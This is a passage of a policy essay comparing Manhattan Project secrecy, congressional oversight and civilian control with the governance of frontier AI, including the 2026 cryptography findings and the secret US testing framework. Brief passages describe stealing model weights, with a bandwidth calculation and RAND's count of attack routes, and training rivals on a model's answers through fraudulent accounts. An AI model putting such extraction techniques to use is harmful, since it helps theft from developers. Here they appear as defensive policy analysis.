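Compartmentalisation slowed some of the work and made some of it dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, described both effects in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The technicians who ran the laboratory's calculating machines solved three problems in nine months while nobody would tell them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to explain, they solved nine in three months, partly because they found better ways to organise the work. At Oak Ridge, staff who stored enriched uranium didn't know that too much in one place could start a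 chain reaction until Los Alamos sent scientists to warn them.

The system also failed to stop the most damaging spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with a British team, worked on implosion and told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, separately passed on some of the same information. Compartmentalisation could not keep the design from Fuchs because he needed it for his job.

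The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It could not save much more, because the country still had to find uranium and build its own reactors and chemical plants. Wellerstein thinks secrecy seemed to work better against Germany and Japan mainly because their spies achieved little in the United States, where they missed several prominent leaks.

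On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government itself published the Smyth Report. It explained fission, the rival ways of making fissile material and how the project was organised. Officials withheld implosion and the details of the barrier used at the K-25 uranium enrichment plant. The report also showed the project's scientists what they could now discuss in public.

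The censors made at least one revealing change. Soviet readers noticed that the bookshop edition left out a sentence from the first printing about the unexpected loss of neutrons that had shut down Hanford's first reactor.

### Restricted data and the born-secret doctrine

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also put the field under civilian control. The Act created a legal category called restricted data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except data the government decides to release.

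The main history of the system is Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021). Physics World, in a review, reports the book's argument that this definition was extremely far-reaching. Officials could read it to mean that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", whoever thinks of it. Ordinary classification works differently:

| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted data |
|---|---|---|
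| Legal basis | Mainly presidential orders | An act of Congress |
| How it becomes secret | An official decides to classify it | Automatically, if it fits the definition |
| Whose information it covers | The government's own, or what others produce for it | Anyone's, on the born-secret reading |
| How it becomes public | Officials declassify it, often after a set time | Officials must decide to release it |

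The government has applied the doctrine to private research. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist working for KMS Industries, had ideas for producing fusion energy with lasers. The Atomic Energy Commission treated them as restricted data because the physics resembled that of hydrogen bombs. The commission held up the company's work, then let it continue under secrecy rules and at the company's own expense.

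The main court test came in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, factory visits and interviews. The government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing his article, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication that March. He recognised that the ban restricted the press, but feared that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

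The magazine appealed. A researcher helping the defence found declassified reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, so the appeals court never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

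Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* suggests that the lawsuit may even have helped reveal the secret. By suing, the government signaled that Morland's account was worth reading. An attempt to suppress an AI paper could draw attention to it in the same way.

### What would an AI project have to hide?

Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a bomb needs fissile material and an advanced AI model needs advanced chips, and that few countries can make either. But AI work is spread across many firms, which built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

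An AI project would have several kinds of secret, and some would be much easier to keep than others:

| What a rival might want | How much is already public | Prospects for protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ideas | Nearly all | None, because they are in textbooks and published papers |
| Newest training methods | Little | Months, until staff move or rivals work them out |
| Code | Basic tools, but not the developers' own systems | Moderate, since the files are small and easy to copy |
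| Training data | Much of the text, but not the private additions | Moderate for the private additions |
| Model weights | Those of open-weight models | Best of all the files, because they are very large and few people need a copy |
| Chips | Companies sell them openly | Good through control of sales, with little need for secrecy |

The basic ideas are public because AI researchers published freely for years. Google published the transformer in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI described how it built GPT-3. By contrast, physicists stopped publishing on fission about a year after its discovery.

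The newest methods are also hard for a company to keep to itself, because researchers can take ideas to a new job without copying any files. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Meta hired a group of OpenAI's researchers in 2025. Manhattan Project scientists were harder to hire away because there was only one American bomb project.

Some employees steal company files. In January 2026 a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Code and training data are vulnerable to the same kind of theft, though code written for one company's machines may need a lot of work before it runs well on another's.

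Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model trained this way may be worse than the original, but the method can save its maker a lot of research. Unlike a bomb project, an AI developer has customers, so it can ban suspicious accounts but can't hide the answers it sells.

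### How far ahead are the closed models?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2026, a source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The two comparisons differ but overlap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

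Both figures probably understate the lead. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a model trained partly on another's answers may do better on tests than in real work. But even a lead twice as long would be much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests.

Developers have been publishing less since about 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or methods. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers by six months. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the drop came from stricter criteria. Companies still publish a lot when it suits them, as Anthropic did with Kaplan's figures on training compute.

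Secrecy has not delayed competitors for long. OpenAI did not explain how it trained the reasoning model o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model with its weights and a paper describing the method. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, competitors knew what to try, much as every government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. This is only one case, though, and a later method might be harder to guess.

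### Could a government guard only the weights and the newest methods?

A supporter of secrecy could accept that the science is public and guard only what isn't, as the United States did with the bomb after the war. For AI, that would mean protecting model weights and the latest training methods.

The case is strongest for weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy it over a connection of a gigabit a second in a little over two hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a megabit a second, the same theft would take:

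8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

Limiting outbound network traffic could slow the theft of a model's weights so much that an open-weight model might be nearly as good by the time the thief had them all. Anthropic adopted a version of this defence in 2025, but a company that serves millions of customers has to let a lot of data out. The limit also doesn't stop an insider who can remove a disk.

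In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They thought nobody could yet protect weights from a determined attack by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument for government involvement, but a government could help without owning the developer.

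Keeping training methods secret would require something closer to Groves's compartments. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was already limiting who could know about or discuss certain projects. Such limits may get easier to maintain if AI agents do more of the research, since fewer people would need to know the methods. But the people with the most complete knowledge would still be the most useful to foreign intelligence services, as Fuchs was to the Soviet Union.

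A few months' lead could be valuable if AI is progressing quickly or if a developer uses the time to make its model safer. But secrecy would make that safety work harder. Outside researchers couldn't examine the strongest models, and staff who knew only their own part might miss a danger, as the people who stored uranium at Oak Ridge did. A project could reduce this risk by sharing what it learns about dangerous behaviour while keeping its methods secret from rivals.

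### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026 the American government tried to restrict one line of AI research, on encryption, much as it had restricted nuclear research. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that nobody has proved that any of the problems suitable for encryption is hard, so someone could find a quick solution at any time.

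The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the agency since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause. VandeHei could not tell whether all three did, but Reuters' sources said they had, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

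The public learned about the matter over one confusing week:

- On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The attack would need an impossibly large quantum computer.
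- On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster.
- On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.
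- On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering permanent rules. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, get the first look at important findings, and limit what customers could do with the models.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after mixed messages from government and industry. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency had meanwhile confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

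Secrecy makes more sense for research on breaking encryption than for most AI research. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, but a practical way to break encryption might need only computers. The secret also has to last only until everyone has switched to safer encryption. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing weaknesses but opposes slowing the research that finds them. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, and that people come to trust encryption when it survives attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.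 The joint statement cites her argument approvingly, although its authors had reportedly paused their own work.

The best evidence for her view is that two companies found weaknesses separately. If others have similar models within months, they may find the weaknesses too. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's pause had already delayed it by nearly two months, which is most of a 90-day lead. That lead is an estimate for AI in general, and Chinese models may be further behind at breaking codes.

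The switch to safer encryption will take longer than that. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but Matishak and Martin report that federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Foreign governments are storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and the switch won't protect those. Withholding the methods is therefore a sensible way to gain time. Pausing the research is harder to justify unless the NSA continues the work, because defenders need to know which systems to replace first.

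### What happened when the NSA tried this in the 1970s

The NSA had little competition in cryptography until 1976 and 1977, when researchers at Stanford and MIT published new kinds of encryption that anyone could use. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing such work could violate arms export law. The researchers consulted lawyers and presented their papers anyway.

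In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to keep an encryption device secret. It withdrew the order within months after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise, and in 1981 a panel recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Few papers caused disputes, and academic cryptography continued to grow. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and largely failed again.

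The agency has a better case now than in the 1970s, when it was trying to hold back codes that protect people. The 2026 findings could help attackers. The agency also has to persuade only a few companies instead of a whole academic field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

But this advantage lasts only while a few American companies have the best models. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". The proposed clearances could also exclude many of the companies' own experts. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own discoveries, which is close to how the born-secret doctrine works.

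### What the law allows

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements or who would enforce them. The legal basis is unclear because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or commissions. It does not cover a discovery that a company makes with its own money.

No American law makes AI knowledge born secret. The 1946 Act and its 1954 replacement are the only ones of that kind, and they cover only nuclear information. (If an AI model worked out a new design for a nuclear weapon, that design would presumably be restricted data.) The government does have some narrower powers:

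- **Export controls.** It can require a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreign staff in the United States. In January 2025 it placed such controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it abandoned the rule that May. By Kaplan's account, the rule would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.
- **Patent secrecy.** It can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, as it did with Davida. A company can avoid this by not applying for a patent.
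- **Contracts.** It can make secrecy a condition of its money, data or computers.
- **Theft laws.** It can prosecute people who steal trade secrets, as it did with Ding, but these laws don't stop a company from publishing its own.

Export controls come closest to giving the government power over publication, but they generally exempt published research. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring cryptographers to get an arms-export licence before publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1971 that the government must meet a very heavy burden of justification to stop a newspaper from publishing, even when the material is classified.

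Congress could pass an AI version of the 1946 Act, but a definition as broad as the Act's definition of restricted data would cover work in universities, hospitals and thousands of ordinary firms. A law limited to the weights of the most dangerous models, or to attacks on encryption still in use, would have a better chance in court, especially if the secrecy expired after a fixed time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had little reason to fight the NSA over methods they wanted to keep from competitors anyway, but a developer that publishes its weights would have much more reason to sue.

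## How was the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress, and could that happen again?

Most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing about it. Officials first used money the president controlled, then drew on broad Army accounts, and in 1944 asked seven congressional leaders to help pass disguised funding without debate. A government today could hardly hide a construction project as large as the Manhattan Project, but it could much more easily hide what an AI model can do.

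### From emergency funds to "expediting production"

In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that only five people were considering policy on the bomb: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Conant and Bush (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). The budget director joined them once to discuss money.

Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds that he could spend without explaining each use to Congress. By December 1942 the project needed hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bush advised against asking for the money openly. Wellerstein quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy".

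The Army paid for the Manhattan Project from its general accounts. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, named two in a memorandum to Stimson: the Corps of Engineers budget and a fund called "Expediting Production". When the Army needed to refill these accounts, he and Marshall told a House subcommittee in closed session that part of the request was for a secret project, which they described only "in a general way".

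By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead and that borrowing from other accounts would no longer be enough. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they got another $800 million. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Democratic leader John McCormack and Republican leader Joseph Martin. They explained the bomb and asked the congressmen to hide the money in an Army spending bill and discourage questions about it.

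In June, Stimson made the same request to four senators. One got a phone call an hour beforehand instructing him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, later wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting.

Congress approved the $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the debates in both houses and found nobody who questioned it, though the hearings covered details as small as the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force. The secret nearly got out. Rayburn later told a historian that he had seen one of the briefed congressmen looking guilty beside a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter did not write it.

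### Truman, Engel and Byrnes

Officials hid the project's purpose much better than its existence. As Patterson noted, about 120,000 people worked at the sites, and members of Congress heard from constituents about mysterious plants, expensive housing and waste.

Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in the war effort. In June 1943 his staff asked about the Hanford plant, near Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June and, according to the transcript in *Truman* (2005), said he was one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it, though in fact far more people knew. Truman agreed at once to drop the matter. A month later he told a former Senate colleague in a letter that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. The War Department also refused to let his committee visit the site.

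Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to dissuade. He sat on the House subcommittee for Army spending and toured military sites at his own expense to look for waste. Patterson talked him out of a visit in early 1944. In February 1945 the War Department asked a different subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". Officials admitted spending $1.2 billion on the project but declined to answer several other questions.

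Engel was angry when he heard about this. On 24 February he told Patterson and Groves that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. According to Wellerstein, he threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House. Patterson answered that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and the country's most capable companies supported it.

As a compromise, two of Engel's Republican colleagues suggested showing him roughly how much the Army had spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this and also proposed a tour for a few discreet members of Congress. Engel gave way, and that spring he and several other congressmen visited Oak Ridge. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson thinks readers should treat some of Groves's stories with caution.

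James Byrnes, a former senator who coordinated the war economy, saw the same danger from inside the government. In a memorandum on 3 March 1945, he warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a bomb. He wrote that congressional committees had cooperated so far and might continue to while the war lasted, but would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. He proposed that a few outside scientists review the project. Stimson thought the memorandum nervous and rather silly, and persuaded Roosevelt that the project already had enough eminent scientists.

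### What the secrecy achieved

Because the project was secret, Groves never had to defend a setback in public. An opponent in Congress who knew about the rising cost or the early failures at Y-12 and K-25 could have used them to attack the project.

Congress would probably have funded the bomb anyway, though. The project never took more than about 1% of federal spending, members rarely refused the Army anything during the war, and the leaders who did learn the secret supported it. Keeping the secret from the rest of Congress probably did more to prevent leaks than to protect the budget, but it did not prevent many. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood 2014), and Soviet intelligence learned far more about the bomb than most of the members who voted to fund it.

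The main drawback of the secrecy was that very few people thought about what to do with the bomb. Wellerstein writes that fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy. They began the work because they feared a German bomb. As it went on, they came to assume, mostly without discussion, that the United States would use its own bombs, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan.

Stimson set up an advisory group, the Interim Committee, only in May 1945, and it included no sitting member of Congress. Fehner and Gosling record that it met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide on 1 June, so the contractors could comment on the future of atomic energy when almost no elected representatives had heard of it. Wellerstein blames this haste and secrecy for the lack of any coherent atomic policy, domestic or foreign, when the war ended. Officials also planned on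 the mistaken belief that the United States could keep its monopoly for a long time.

Even the vice president could be left out. Truman became vice president in January 1945 and president when Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson gave him a full briefing on 25 April, less than four months before Hiroshima.

Hiding the cost may also have added to the pressure to use the bomb, because people who have spent a fortune in secret have an extra reason to produce something dramatic. Szilard, the physicist who had urged his colleagues to stop publishing, recalled that Byrnes asked him in May 1945 how Congress would fund atomic research if it saw no results for the money already spent. This is one man's recollection, and ending the war was a much stronger motive.

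### Oversight of secret programmes since the 1970s

The wartime methods outlived the war. Aftergood says the project set the pattern for Cold War programmes with "black" budgets and minimal notice to Congress. Congress did little to change this until the mid-1970s, when investigations revealed assassination plots and illegal domestic spying. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Later laws specified whom officials have to tell:

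| Activity | Who must normally hear about it | What officials can do in the most sensitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work in general | Both intelligence committees | Withhold some details to protect sources and methods |
| Covert action abroad | Both intelligence committees, after the president approves it in writing | Tell only eight congressional leaders |
| Pentagon "special access" programme | The armed services and appropriations committees, 30 days before it starts | Give some of the information only to each committee's chair and senior minority member |

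Congress also has more control over the money now. The Pentagon can still move several billion dollars a year between accounts, but it generally has to notify the committees. Classified budgets still exist, and Edmondson points out that some of the CIA's activities do not appear in the public spending bills. But the committees receive secret documents that explain what the money under the vague headings is for.

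An AI project the size of the Manhattan Project would not fit inside the American intelligence budget. At the wartime project's peak share of GDP, it would cost about $130 billion a year, while the entire intelligence budget, whose total the government now publishes, was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. A secret programme costing one or two billion dollars would fit easily.

The rules also have gaps. Only eight leaders hear about the most sensitive covert actions, one more than Stimson briefed in 1944, and they may have no expert to ask. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer.

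Officials can also avoid Congress by finding money elsewhere. In the 1980s Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. White House staff kept the Contras supplied with money from foreign governments, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran, and Congress learned of the arms sales from the press.

Stimson went to congressional leaders in 1944 because he needed Congress to fund the project. Private investors already fund AI, so an administration that wants only early access to a company's model, or a promise about how the company will use it, may not need an appropriation. It might not have to tell any committee either, since a voluntary arrangement with a company is not necessarily an intelligence activity or a special access programme.

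### Could a government hide an AI project?

A very large data centre is about as hard to hide as Oak Ridge was, and many more people can now look for it. Commercial satellites photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Developers apply for building permits, and for air-pollution permits that list their backup generators. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence to estimate how much power the largest sites can draw. A government could avoid some of the permits by building on a military base, but commercial and foreign government satellites could still photograph the site.

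Company accounts would also make the spending hard to hide. Publicly traded companies have to report their capital spending every quarter, so an unexplained $130 billion would stand out. But officials can legally excuse companies from some bookkeeping rules for national security reasons. A company can also report a total without naming the customer, and privately held companies publish much less.

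A single training run would be far easier to conceal than a whole project. Suppose a government wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. It would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling, these would draw about 40 megawatts, less than 1% of the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho's giant run would need. Newer chips would draw less. That much compute, about $0.8 billion of hardware, would be enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, and a government could rent it from a cloud company without constructing a building. Getting the researchers and methods without anyone noticing would be harder.

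A model's abilities are even easier to hide. A satellite image may show how much power a site uses, but two models trained at the same site for the same time can differ greatly in ability. Usually only the developer's staff and a few outside testers know how capable an unreleased model is. Developers do sometimes announce a model without releasing it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of safety concerns. The public learned of the models' progress on encryption months after the NSA did.

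Oak Ridge was the same kind of secret. Thousands of Tennesseans could see the plants, and Engel eventually got a tour, but no one could tell from the buildings what the uranium was for.

### The unpublished rules of 2026

By then the American government had decided to keep some of its rules for testing AI secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which officials design classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

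The administration said in early August that it had finished its voluntary framework for evaluating AI models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the details, which only participating companies would know. The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the arrangements as secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

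Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and suggested changes, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Meanwhile, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats were writing to ask which agencies made the decisions, by what standards and under what legal authority. They had good reason to ask, because on 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. After seeing that, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

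Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the administration's AI framework, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

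The public was also getting less information about the tests themselves. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter asking about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's small AI testing office, had received orders to stop publishing its findings. By November the center had stopped publishing them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

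Some of this secrecy can reasonably be defended, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and attackers could learn from it which weaknesses worry the government most. But neither reason applies to the questions Gillibrand asked. A column in Semafor defended the government differently, arguing that it was not concealing much because it had not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. If so, publishing the framework would have revealed little.

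The framework was much less secret than the Manhattan Project. Its existence was public, senators could complain about it openly, and a private group could sue for the documents under a law that did not exist in 1944. But the public still could not tell which models the government considered dangerous, or why.

The framework could also miss a model that nobody plans to release. Its 30-day period ends when a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own use might never submit it. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether to legally require testing before release.

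Congress could go further and require the NSA and developers to report dangerous capabilities to its committees in confidence, even in models a company did not plan to release. Confidential reports would not expose the tests or help attackers. But the committees would need technical staff with permission to read them. Without such staff, members would be in much the same position as Elmer Thomas, who had to judge a request for $800 million at the meeting where he first heard of fission.

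## Who should control the technology, civilians or the military?

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would run the plants and laboratories that most members had funded without knowing it. In 1946 it gave them to a civilian commission, which spent most of its effort building nuclear weapons because presidents and Congress wanted them. With AI, too, the choice between a civilian and a military agency will probably matter less than who sets the goals, who can refuse to take part and who can inspect the work.

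### What the May-Johnson bill allowed

In the summer of 1945 two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted an atomic energy law for Stimson's Interim Committee. They modelled the new organisation on the Manhattan Project and wanted experts to run it with little political interference. Part-time commissioners would serve indefinitely, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. A full-time administrator would manage the daily work. The commission could acquire property, run plants, conduct research and regulate every use of nuclear energy.

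Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, with President Truman's support. It explicitly allowed members of the armed forces to serve as administrator and deputy, though it did not put the Army in charge. These two full-time officials would probably have dominated the nine part-time commissioners. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the bill stalled in the Senate because such clauses seemed to allow indirect military influence. The bill also set prison terms of up to ten years for security breaches.

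Groves, Bush and Conant told a House committee that the commission needed these sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy.

### The scientists' campaign

Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge disagreed. They had tolerated military control of research during the war, Fehner and Gosling write, but found it unacceptable in peacetime. Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey were among the leading critics. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Levi, a law professor who helped the Chicago scientists, objected that the bill amounted to a judgement about how best to carry out research. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that scientists were lobbying Congress and the press, and that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

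The Nuclear Museum says the vast majority of Manhattan Project scientists opposed the bill. But three of the most famous, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with some misgivings) Oppenheimer, thought it acceptable.

The campaign worked partly because the subject was new. Neither party had a settled position on atomic energy, and few members of Congress understood it, so Congress listened to the people who did. The House committee began rewriting the bill, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support late in 1945.

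### McMahon's bill and the Canadian spy case

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, chaired a special committee on atomic energy. On 20 December he introduced a replacement bill that called for five full-time commissioners and made no exception to let serving officers take the posts. Fehner and Gosling record that Groves objected to the bill's weak security, the small role it gave the military, and the full-time requirement, which he thought would put off the most eminent candidates.

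McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. This was a little unfair, since the commission May and Johnson proposed would also have been formally civilian, but the argument worked in a country that had long distrusted standing armies.

Then, on 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of spying. Canada arrested 22 people. In a closed session, Groves told McMahon's committee that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project. Senators responded by toughening the bill, renaming its section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and adding to it the broad category of restricted data. The scientists had kept officers out of the top posts but lost much of the freedom to share their work.

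Vandenberg wanted the armed forces to have a formal voice too. His first proposal would have let a military board review almost anything the commission did that affected defence. After public protests, he accepted a weaker Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult about military uses of atomic energy. The committee could not veto the commission's decisions, but it could appeal them to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take the dispute to the president.

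The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 1 June, the House approved its version by 265 to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

### What the 1946 Act set up

The Act had four main parts:

- **A civilian commission.** The president appointed five full-time commissioners, with the Senate's approval, for staggered five-year terms. An officer still had to head the division for military applications.
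- **A state monopoly.** The government owned all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. The commission could distribute material for research and medicine, but the government remained the owner.
- **Limits on patents.** Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The commission could also require the owners of some other nuclear patents to license them.
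- **A joint committee of Congress.** The commission had to keep nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed".

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fixed much of what had been wrong with wartime oversight. Its members had their own staff, access to secrets and control over nuclear legislation, so they could follow the programme for years instead of judging it at one meeting.

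But Congress passed the Act without knowing that Roosevelt had secretly promised Britain that the two countries would keep sharing nuclear technology. The Act's secrecy rules broke that promise. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the agreement.

### What the civilian commission did

The Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. The United States had about 13 nuclear weapons that year, about 1,700 by 1954 and more than 18,000 by 1960. The commission was much more cautious about general science. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes how James Fisk, the commission's first director of research, declined to run a federal programme for university science before Congress had created a National Science Foundation.

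Civilian control made some difference at first. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody of the country's atomic bombs, and Truman refused. But by the end of the 1950s the military held most of the stockpile.

The commission had a civilian head and civilian advisers, but the president decided whether it would pursue the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's scientific advisers under Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one. The commissioners advised against it by three to two. McMahon, who had led the push for civilian control, urged Truman to go ahead, and Truman did in January 1950. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the weapon, among other things, counted against him.

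### How the 1954 Act let companies in

The 1946 Act had almost no provisions on private use of nuclear energy, and its rules on ownership, patents and secrecy made a private power station practically impossible. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a civilian industry, and in 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act. Companies could now own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and use government-owned fissile material. They could not own the material until 1964.

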